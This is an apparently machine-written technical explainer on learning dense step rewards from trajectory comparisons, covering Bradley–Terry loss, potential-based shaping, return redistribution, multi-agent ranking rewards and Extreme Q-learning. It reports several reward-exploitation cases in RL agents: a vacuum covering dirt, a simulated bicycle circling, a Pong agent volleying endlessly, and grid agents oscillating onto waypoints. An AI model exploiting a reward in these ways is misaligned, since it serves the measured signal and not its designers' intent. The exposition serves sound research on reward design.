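# Learning dense implicit rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories

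## One result for many decisions: the problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end. In a simulated battle, a common test for agents that have to cooperate, several units each make a move at every step, and the team wins or loses after hundreds of moves. The result does not show which moves mattered. A winning team will have made some good moves, many indifferent ones and probably a few blunders, and training must still determine which to make more likely next time. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps, and which agents, contributed to an outcome.

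One line of research learns rewards from comparisons. A person or a short program marks which of two finished battles went better. A model then learns a score that agrees with many such comparisons and breaks down into a reward for each step. The agent trains on these step-by-step rewards, called a dense reward, instead of a single result at the end. Learning a dense reward is easier than determining whether it favours the behaviour its designers intended.

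### States, actions and values

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual formalism. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The full sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory $\tau$, and its length $T$ is the horizon. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole response.

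The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If only the last step carries a reward, the return is simply the terminal outcome, apart from discounting. Three quantities describe what a policy can expect:

- the state value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$;
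- the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on;
- the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

The Bellman equation ties each value to the values one step later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

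Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a small task in which the agent has two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. Suppose the reward is 1, there is no discounting, and the agent chooses at random. The starting state is then worth 0.5 and the right first action is worth 1, so that action's advantage is +0.5. Every later action has an advantage of zero. These advantages show which action to reinforce, but in practice the learner has to estimate them.

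Most of the training methods that matter here use such estimates in the same way. Policy-gradient training moves the policy's parameters along the average of $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t$, which makes an action more likely when its estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ is positive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of data does not drag the policy too far. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, supplies the estimate itself:

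$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The trace parameter $\lambda$ sets the mix of short and long returns. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses the observed reward for one step and the learned value function for the rest; when $\lambda$ is 1, it uses the whole observed return. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the answer.

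### Why a terminal outcome teaches slowly

When GRPO scores only the final outcome, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. If 16 are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each token in a wrong one about −0.6. An abandoned false start in a correct answer gets the same +1.7 as the step that solved the problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. But trajectories have been getting longer. Zhang gives lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. In one software-engineering set-up Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In an episode that long, one wrong tool call at turn 3 can cause the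 whole attempt to fail, and dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty.

Averaging over enough episodes eventually separates good actions from bad ones, but the number needed can be large. Schulman and colleagues point out in their work on GAE that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the horizon, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. If each of $T$ moves adds an independent random amount of similar size to the final result, the noise around any single move has a variance roughly proportional to $T$, so a battle four times as long needs roughly four times as many repetitions to reveal the same move's effect.

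A value function reduces this noise, but the learner has to fit it to the same scarce outcomes. One-step methods (temporal-difference learning) update each value from the estimate at the next state, so information about the outcome has to pass backwards through the states. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias is exponential in the number of steps of delay. They also prove that for methods that average whole returns (Monte Carlo methods), the number of states a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially. *DeepSeekMath* cites a version of the same difficulty as a reason for dropping the value function: when only the last token carries a reward, it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token.

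Designers can write a dense reward by hand, but they often regret it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera sees no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up. A reward given only for reaching the goal is less open to such exploitation, which is why designers accept terminal outcomes.

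The problem so far is assigning credit across time, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". In a team, credit must also be assigned across agents. Even if we knew that step 140 decided the battle, every unit on the team moved at that step, and one of them may have contributed nothing. Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in the undated working paper *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a dense reward for the team does not solve this second problem, since a team-level advantage still sends the same signal to every agent. The problem matters most when agents train with shared information but must afterwards act alone, each on its own observations.

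### Where the comparisons come from

A trajectory comparison is a label that marks which of two trajectories is better. The first source of such labels is people. Wirth and colleagues argue that trajectories are the easiest thing for people to compare. A judge comparing two finished trajectories only has to look at what happened, whereas comparing two actions in a given state requires foreseeing the long-run consequences of both. But the judge doesn't say which part of the trajectory determined the choice, so the algorithm is left with the credit problem of working that out.

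*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known procedure. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. The team stored a tie as a half-and-half label and discarded the pairs that the contractors could not compare. The clips were segments of trajectories and generally began in different states, so one clip may look better only because it started from a better position. Wirth and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different starting states, while Christiano and colleagues held that their results overcame this difficulty in practice.

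The second source needs no judge, because where the environment reports an outcome, a program can rank finished episodes by it. Christiano and colleagues did this to build a synthetic judge for their experiments. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) made it the core of a training method, ranking the agent's own trajectories by their sparse reward. Bui and colleagues do the same for teams and discard ties. When the only outcomes are wins and losses, discarding ties removes most pairs if wins are rare. For example, a hundred stored battles make 4,950 pairs, but if the team has won three of them, only 291 pairs join a win to a loss and carry a label. If it has won none, there is nothing to learn from, so ranking can't help the team find its first success, though it can spread a signal over time once some successes exist.

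A comparison of two trajectories records which has the higher return, but not by how much. Returns of 10, 11 and 500 produce the same labels as returns of 10, 400 and 500. How much this loss of information matters depends on whether outcomes are random. Memarian and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, two reward functions that put all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies. This is because the best policy in such an environment steers to the best reachable trajectory, which depends only on the order. The result fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always returns 5 and a risky one returns 0 or 9 with equal probability. The safe action is better on average, 5 against 4.5. If the 9 is replaced by 20, the order of the three returns is unchanged, but the risky action now averages 10. Bui and colleagues therefore warn that a model that ranks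 episodes well may not be calibrated to the actual outcomes.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their simulated robot tasks, a model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the true reward totals, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, where they clipped the rewards, neither approach was consistently better.

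The labels train a reward, which can be explicit or implicit. An explicit reward model has a separate output for the reward at each step, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. The program computes an implicit reward from a value function or a policy trained on the comparisons. Bui and colleagues, for example, use $Q$ and $V$. In both cases, the learned objective is the expected trajectory score under the fitted reward. It can differ from the intended objective, which is what the designers want to maximise.

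### Early preference learning and its rival

Preference-based reinforcement learning took shape around 2011 and 2012. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences over whole trajectories and fitted a score to a few summary features of each one. Wirth and colleagues observe that this avoids credit assignment by ignoring the order of events. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons to infer a probability distribution over policies directly, which required a sensible measure of distance between trajectories. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offered a formal framework. Their first implementation already derived its preferences from the utilities observed for trajectories, so automatic labels are about as old as the field. From each sampled state, they ran trajectories beginning with each available action, compared the results, and trained a classifier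 to rank the actions.

These systems handled small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up by using a neural network to compute the reward at each step. They added its outputs over each clip and fitted the sums to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human labels. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the fitted reward for Pong sometimes captured only part of the true one, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not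 to score them, and it kept up endless volleys.

A year later came a rival approach, reward redistribution, which keeps the numerical outcome and regresses on it. In RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al.), a recurrent neural network reads the sequence of states and actions and predicts the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. For example, if the predicted chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent after a flanking move, the move earns 0.3. As long as the redistributed rewards add up to the original return in every episode, the optimal policies stay the same, even if the split is poor. A good split speeds up learning. In the ideal case, each step's expected reward equals the difference between consecutive action values, so the expected future reward is zero and an action's value can be estimated by averaging its immediate reward.

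Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, work with a plainer version, which chooses step rewards $\hat R$ to minimise the squared error between their sum and the episode's return $R_{\text{ep}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R_{\text{ep}}(\tau) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This assumes that the return is roughly a sum of step contributions, which is reasonable for the distance a robot runs but less so for a result that depends on a combination of moves. Summing over every step also takes a lot of computation for long episodes, so Ren and colleagues predict the return from $K$ randomly chosen steps, scaled up by $T/K$. They show that this sampling adds a penalty on the variance of the rewards within a trajectory, which vanishes when $K = T$. If $K = 1$ and episodes have equal length, each state–action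 pair gets the average return of the trajectories that contain it, divided by $T$, which amounts to spreading credit evenly.

Regression keeps the magnitudes that ranking discards, but it needs a numerical outcome, which a person who can only say that one attempt looked better than another cannot provide. Both approaches also have little information for assigning credit to individual steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, regression must infer 1,000 rewards from one number, and Ren and colleagues concede that some solutions fit the returns well but do little to guide the policy. A comparison provides even less information than a numerical return. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that most preference-based methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model and do not address how to assign credit within a trajectory.

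## What the Bradley–Terry likelihood fixes and what it leaves open

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For trajectories, the rating is the trajectory score $F$, the sum of the learned step rewards $\hat r$:

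$$F(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(F(A)-F(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88. Christiano and colleagues leave out the discount, which treats the judge as indifferent to when something happens within a clip, while Bui and colleagues keep it. Training minimises the log loss. If the label puts A above B, the pair costs

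$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(F(A)-F(B)\big).$$

The loss is 0.127 when the preferred trajectory scores 2 higher than the other, 0.693 when they tie, and 2.127 when the preferred trajectory scores 2 lower.

### The same push for every step

Take a small game in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and leave before time runs out. In trajectory A it takes the key, opens the door and exits, which is a win. In trajectory B it takes the key, wanders off and waits, which is a loss. Ignore discounting, and let $p$ be the model's probability that A is better. If each kind of step $x$ has its own reward, the slope of the loss is

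$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(x)}=-(1-p)\,\big[n_A(x)-n_B(x)\big],$$

where $n_A(x)$ and $n_B(x)$ count how often $x$ occurs in each trajectory. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes every step of A up by the same amount and every step of B down by the same amount. The amount depends only on how far the model was from certainty: $1-p$ is 0.5 before training and 0.12 once the gap reaches 2. Discounting would multiply each push by $\gamma^t$, which depends on when the step happened and not on what it did.

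Both trajectories include taking the key, so the two updates to its reward cancel. The rewards for opening and exiting rise together, and those for wandering and waiting fall together. We cannot tell from this comparison that wandering off was the mistake and that the waiting merely followed.

Separating them requires a different trajectory. Suppose that in trajectory C the agent takes the key, opens the door and then waits there until it loses. When A is compared with C, the rewards for taking the key and opening the door cancel, so the update acts only on the rewards for exiting and waiting. Credit assignment by comparison therefore works a little like solving simultaneous equations, and it depends on having trajectories that overlap in some steps and differ in others. A neural network also assigns credit through shared parameters, since changing the reward for one step changes the rewards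 for steps that look similar. This helps when similar-looking steps have similar effects, but misplaces credit when they don't.

### Three rewards with one loss

Here are three ways to reward the steps of A and B.

| Reward | key | open | exit | wander | wait | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-loaded | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Progress | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
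| Erratic | 5 | −4 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three rewards predict A over B with probability 0.88 and incur a loss of 0.127, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer one to another. Yet they would guide an agent very differently. The end-loaded reward only repeats the terminal outcome, the progress reward gives credit for each useful step, and the erratic reward penalizes the agent by 4 for opening the door it needs to go through.

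They differ from one another by potential-based shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to each step reward the discounted change in potential:

$$\hat r'(s,a,s')=\hat r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

A potential of 1 for holding the key, 2 for standing at the open door and 0 everywhere else turns the end-loaded reward into the progress reward. Exiting, for instance, takes the agent from potential 2 to potential 0, so the reward for exiting drops from 2 to 0. Potentials of 5 for the key and 1 for the door turn the end-loaded reward into the erratic reward. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the additions telescope to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once. The start and the end both have potential 0 here, so the scores do not change.

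In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a reward shaped in this way has the same optimal policies as the original. When $\gamma=1$, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state and that this state has potential 0. In the proof, subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the original optimal action values gives values that satisfy the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. This shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

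They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form can change the optimal policy in some environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, the rider would have lost the reward it gained by approaching the goal when it rode away again.

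### Why the choice still affects learning

An agent that computes exact values can ignore the differences between the three rewards. Suppose its policy chooses between opening and wandering at random once it holds the key. The exact advantage of opening is then +1 under all three, because subtracting the state's value cancels the differences between them.

But an agent in training doesn't have exact values. Suppose its value function is zero everywhere, as it roughly is at the start, and it uses one-step advantages, the case $\lambda=0$ of generalised advantage estimation. Opening the door then has an estimated advantage of 0 under the end-loaded reward, +1 under the progress reward and −4 under the erratic one. The first update therefore reinforces this correct action under the progress reward, suppresses it under the erratic reward and does neither under the end-loaded reward. Using whole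 returns instead gives 2, 1 and −3, so the estimate for the erratic reward still has the wrong sign until the agent has seen enough episodes to estimate the baseline.

Cutting episodes short causes a related problem. If a rollout stops at the open door and the learner counts nothing beyond it, the door's potential of 2 or 1 stays in the return. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee requires a potential of zero where training cuts an episode off, as well as at true endings. This condition is hard to impose on a potential hidden inside a learned reward.

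Clipping and normalisation also cause problems. A step worth +5 followed by five steps worth −1 each adds up to zero, but after clipping to the range from −1 to 1 the total is −4. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation keeps the optimal policy but shrinks the useful signal when the rewards vary widely. Over the six steps of A and B, the standard deviation is 0.75 for the end-loaded and progress rewards and 3.9 for the erratic reward. After normalisation, the gap between winning and losing is 2.7 for the end-loaded and progress rewards but only 0.5 for the erratic reward.

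With few samples, shaping acts like a prior belief. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a value-learning agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its action values. Under the erratic reward, the agent in effect starts with a value of 5 for holding the key and 1 for standing at the open door. Enough experience will correct these values, but an agent that acts on its early estimates may take a long time to gather it.

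A good potential can greatly speed up learning. The ideal one is the optimal value function, which gives optimal actions a shaped reward of exactly zero and mistakes a negative one. In the key-and-door game, the shaped reward is −2 for wandering and 0 for everything else, so the whole penalty falls on the one decision that lost the game. The Bradley–Terry loss of that reward is again 0.127. Müller and Kudenko found that even with an ideal potential, learning speed depends on the agent's initial action values. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent with this shaping learned quickly when its action values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

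### Scale, constants and episode length

The general model includes an inverse temperature $\beta$, so that $P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta[F(A)-F(B)])$. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so most methods set $\beta$ to 1, which fixes the units of reward. A gap of 2 in $F$ then means that the judge picks the better trajectory 88 per cent of the time.

The size of the gap can thus be inferred only from the judge's errors. If a program labels the pairs by their outcomes and never errs, the labels don't fix the reward's scale. Tripling the end-loaded reward raises the gap from 2 to 6 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.0025, and a larger multiple would cut it further. No finite reward minimises the loss when the scores can order all the labelled pairs correctly. Christiano and colleagues, who had human labels, assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per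 cent of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. This caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent, but it still doesn't fix the scale when the labels are error-free.

Bui and colleagues control the scale by adding a penalty, $\lambda_R$ times the average squared step reward. In the key-and-door game with the single pair A and B, a $\lambda_R$ of about 0.7 gives a gap of 2 and a tenth of that gives a gap of 3.8, so the size of the fitted rewards depends as much on the penalty as on the data. The penalty also determines how the credit is divided, though for a reason unrelated to the task. Among rewards that produce a gap of 2, the penalty is lowest with +0.5 on opening and exiting, −0.5 on wandering and waiting, and 0 on the key. This divides the credit evenly over the steps that differ, which is as uninformative as we would expect from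 the gradient.

Adding a constant to every step reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two trajectories of the same length, because both scores rise equally. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, show that this can stop an algorithm from converging. Their method fits action values directly to comparisons of equal-length segments. The added constant raises these values, so repeated policy improvement can push them up without ever reaching a maximum. A squared penalty on the implied rewards makes the solution unique and keeps it near zero.

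Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior scores best when trajectories differ in length. Suppose an agent can win in three steps with a score of 2 or lose in ten steps with a score of 0. Adding 1 to every step gives 5 for winning and 10 for losing. Subtracting 2 instead gives −4 for winning, while giving up after one step, if possible, would give −2. Neither change would affect the loss on clips of equal length. Müller and Kudenko explain why this does not contradict the shaping theorem. A constant shift $c$ equals shaping with the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, but final states need potential 0, so the shift is not shaping in a task that ends.

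Christiano and colleagues subtracted the mean from their learned rewards because the comparisons do not determine it. This was harmless in their experiments, where they had removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths does constrain the mean, but it can let the model predict the winner from length alone. If wins are usually quicker than losses, a reward of −0.2 per step predicts a three-step win over a ten-step loss with 80 per cent confidence but contains no information about any action.

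### What unlimited comparisons would settle

More data can remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much would remain with infinitely many comparisons. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known $\beta$, as they assume, comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to two kinds of change, neither of which would make an exact optimiser's policy worse. One is potential-based shaping in which all starting states share the same potential, since this subtracts the same amount from every score and cancels in the difference. The even split above, which scores A at 1 and B at −1, is the end-loaded reward shaped this way with a starting potential of 1. The other is any change to the reward on steps that the agent can never reach.

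Comparisons of fragments of every length would remove even the ambiguity due to shaping. If a judge compared opening the door with wandering off, as single steps, the predicted probability of preferring opening would be 50 per cent under the end-loaded reward, 88 under the progress reward and 73 under the erratic reward. In practice, though, Christiano and colleagues found that on simulated robots they would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to match the results from clips. The theoretical result also requires a judge to score only what happens inside the fragment and ignore where it leaves the agent. Whether people's choices fit this model is an empirical question.

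Labels without errors contain less information than noisy ones because they give only the order of the trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that this order leaves the reward's scale and shaping undetermined, and possibly more. When transitions are random, the order may not be enough to find the best policy, for example when the choice is between a certain return of 5 and a gamble on 0 or 9. Comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories would be enough, and would leave only shaping, scale and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined.

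These results describe the limit of infinite data, and a real data set leaves much more of the reward undetermined. The three rewards are equivalent only on the trajectories that the comparisons cover. If the model is trained only on A and B and gives waiting a reward of 0 wherever it happens, then trajectory C, in which the agent waits at the open door, scores 0 under the end-loaded reward but 2 under the progress reward. That is as much as a win, so an agent trained on the progress reward has no reason to leave. Proper shaping would have given waiting at the door a reward of −2.

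### When the outcome is not a sum

Like return regression, this model adds up step rewards, and some outcomes do not fit a sum. Suppose a door opens if two levers are both up or both down. The agent sets the left lever first and cannot observe it when setting the right one. To match the labels, setting the right lever up must earn a higher reward than setting it down if the left lever is up, and a lower reward if the left lever is down. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, and the model's best fit over all the win–loss pairs predicts 50 per cent for each.

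The sum fails partly because the state doesn't record the position of the left lever. If it did, the reward for the right lever could depend on that position, and a sum would fit perfectly. A state that contains the whole history can in principle always represent the outcome by placing all of it on the last step, but the learner then has the same sparse reward it started with.

A sum of rewards can also rank every win above every loss and still be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose a task has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and the reward is 1 for each successful stage. A win then scores 10 and a loss at most 9. But a policy that always completes exactly nine stages averages 9 and never wins, while one that completes all ten half the time and none otherwise averages 5 and wins half its episodes. All losses tie under win–loss labels, so the labels never penalise a high score for a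 near miss. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study such all-success outcomes and prove that learning to maximise them from a fixed data set can take exponentially many trajectories.

### Rankings when several agents learn

When several agents each pursue their own reward, there is usually no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the shaping theorem to this setting. Potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium, and any other form of shaping can change them in some game.

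Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, ask when a reward learned from rankings can replace the original reward without changing a game's equilibria. They hold the policies of all agents but one fixed, so that the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If transitions are deterministic and the learned reward ranks all the trajectories of that problem in the same order as the original, then by the theorem of Memarian and colleagues the agent's best responses stay the same. If this holds for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the game has the same equilibria under both rewards.

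The theorem requires the learned reward to order trajectories exactly, but training only approximates that order from a sample. The proof also assumes that the other agents' policies are deterministic, so that their moves can be computed. If a partner randomises, the agent faces uncertain outcomes even in a deterministic world, and a reward that orders trajectories correctly can still change its best response. The policies in the experiments do randomise, so the theorem motivates the method but does not apply to it as tested.

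Abboud and Gal tested the method on 8, 16 and 32 agents navigating a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, where each agent gets a new destination when it reaches its current one. Agents earn a reward of 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint along their planned path, but the researchers gave them the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. A shared network learned step rewards by ranking 16-step segments. With 16 agents and independent PPO learners, the cumulative original reward reached 2,156, compared with 1,307 using a hand-made potential based on distance and 1,213 without shaping. The advantage disappeared when agents received the environment's reward at every step. Shrinking the learned rewards from the range ±1 to ±0.1 greatly improved training, although this change would make no difference to an exact optimiser.

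Despite the high totals, the trained policies almost never reached a destination. The agents explored little in these runs and learned to step back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward half the time. With 16 agents, the whole team reached about 0.002 destinations per step. Raising the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 increased this to about 0.03, with wide variation between runs. With 32 agents, the same change increased arrivals from 0.01 to 0.12 per step. Teams of 32 with the higher coefficient also collided less on 50 unfamiliar maps, at 4.3 collisions per step compared with 7.8 without shaping.

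Abboud and Gal attribute the oscillation to a loop in which a narrow set of trajectories trains the reward and the reward keeps the agents on those trajectories. But the original reward also encourages oscillation, because it rewards stepping onto a waypoint and doesn't penalize stepping off, the same flaw that led the bicycle to go in circles. A learned reward that ranked trajectories exactly as the original does would preserve that incentive along with the equilibria.

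## Deriving step rewards from a value function or a policy

Methods with an explicit reward model first fit the reward, then learn values and a policy from it. Hejna and Sadigh count up to four networks in such a system, and errors in the reward network spread to the others. But under the Bellman equation, a value function already determines a reward. A policy does too, if we assume it is the best policy for some reward. Implicit methods use this to avoid training a separate reward network.

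### From action values to rewards

Both derivations start from an objective that charges the agent for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

On average, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the reference policy are penalized. The inverse temperature of the Bradley–Terry model, also written $\beta$, is 1 from here on. The reference policy for a language model is usually the model before this training, and for a fixed data set it is the policy that generated the data.

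Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking an action and continuing optimally, minus the later penalties. The value of a state and the best policy then have a closed form:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In state $s$, the agent maximises the average of $Q-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Solving the second formula for $Q$ and substituting it here gives $V(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. This is largest when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

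This $V$ is called a "soft" value because it lies between the average of the action values and their maximum. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) shows that it moves from the average to the maximum as $\beta$ falls. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door game holds the key, and the reference policy is equally likely to open the door (worth 2) or wander off (worth 0). The soft value is 1.05 when $\beta=10$, 1.43 when $\beta=1$ and 1.93 when $\beta=0.1$.

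The Bellman equation has the same form as before, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Hejna and Sadigh prove that, for a fixed policy, this mapping is one-to-one: each reward has one $Q$, and each $Q$ has one reward. If transitions are deterministic, the expectation is simply the value of the next state, which gives the Q/V residual $\hat r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. Their method, Inverse Preference Learning, puts this residual into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of an explicit reward, so the comparisons train $Q$. With a discounted trajectory score, as in the version by Bui and colleagues, the terms rearrange to

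$$F(\tau)=V(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]-\gamma^T V(s_T).$$

The score is thus a sum of advantages with a correction at each end. In a finished episode $V(s_T)$ is 0, but in a clip from the middle of an episode both corrections matter. They let the model account for one clip starting from a better position than the other.

### Why the state value needs its own loss

The comparison loss alone doesn't make $V$ a value function. Suppose $V$ wrongly assigns a value of 10 to the state after wandering off. If $Q$ for wandering also rises by 10, the residual doesn't change, so neither do the score and the loss. But $Q$ now ranks wandering above opening the door. To prevent this, training must constrain $V$ to equal the soft value of $Q$.

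Calculating the soft value directly means summing over every possible action, which is impractical if actions are continuous or very numerous. With a fixed data set there is a further difficulty, because most of those actions never occurred and the network's estimates for them may be badly wrong. Garg and colleagues avoid both problems with a loss, usually called Extreme-V, that needs only the actions in the data:

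$$L(V)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}-\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}-1\Big].$$

The derivative with respect to $V(s)$ is zero when $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$ averages 1 over the actions taken in that state. This is equivalent to the probabilities of $\pi^*$ summing to 1, and the $V(s)$ that satisfies it is the soft value. In the example above, the state after wandering has a $V$ of 10, but its only action, waiting, is worth 0. With $\beta=1$, the loss at that state is 9, and minimizing it lowers $V$.

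The loss is asymmetric. When $\beta=1$, an action whose $Q$ is 2 above $V$ adds 4.4 to the loss, while one whose $Q$ is 2 below adds only 1.1, so $V$ settles above the average $Q$. Extreme Q-learning takes its name from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Garg and colleagues derived the loss by assuming that errors in $Q$ follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, but the minimiser is the soft value whether or not the assumption holds. The exponential can cause problems in practice. At $\beta=0.1$, the same gap of 2 produces a term of about 485 million. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) aims to make the method more stable.

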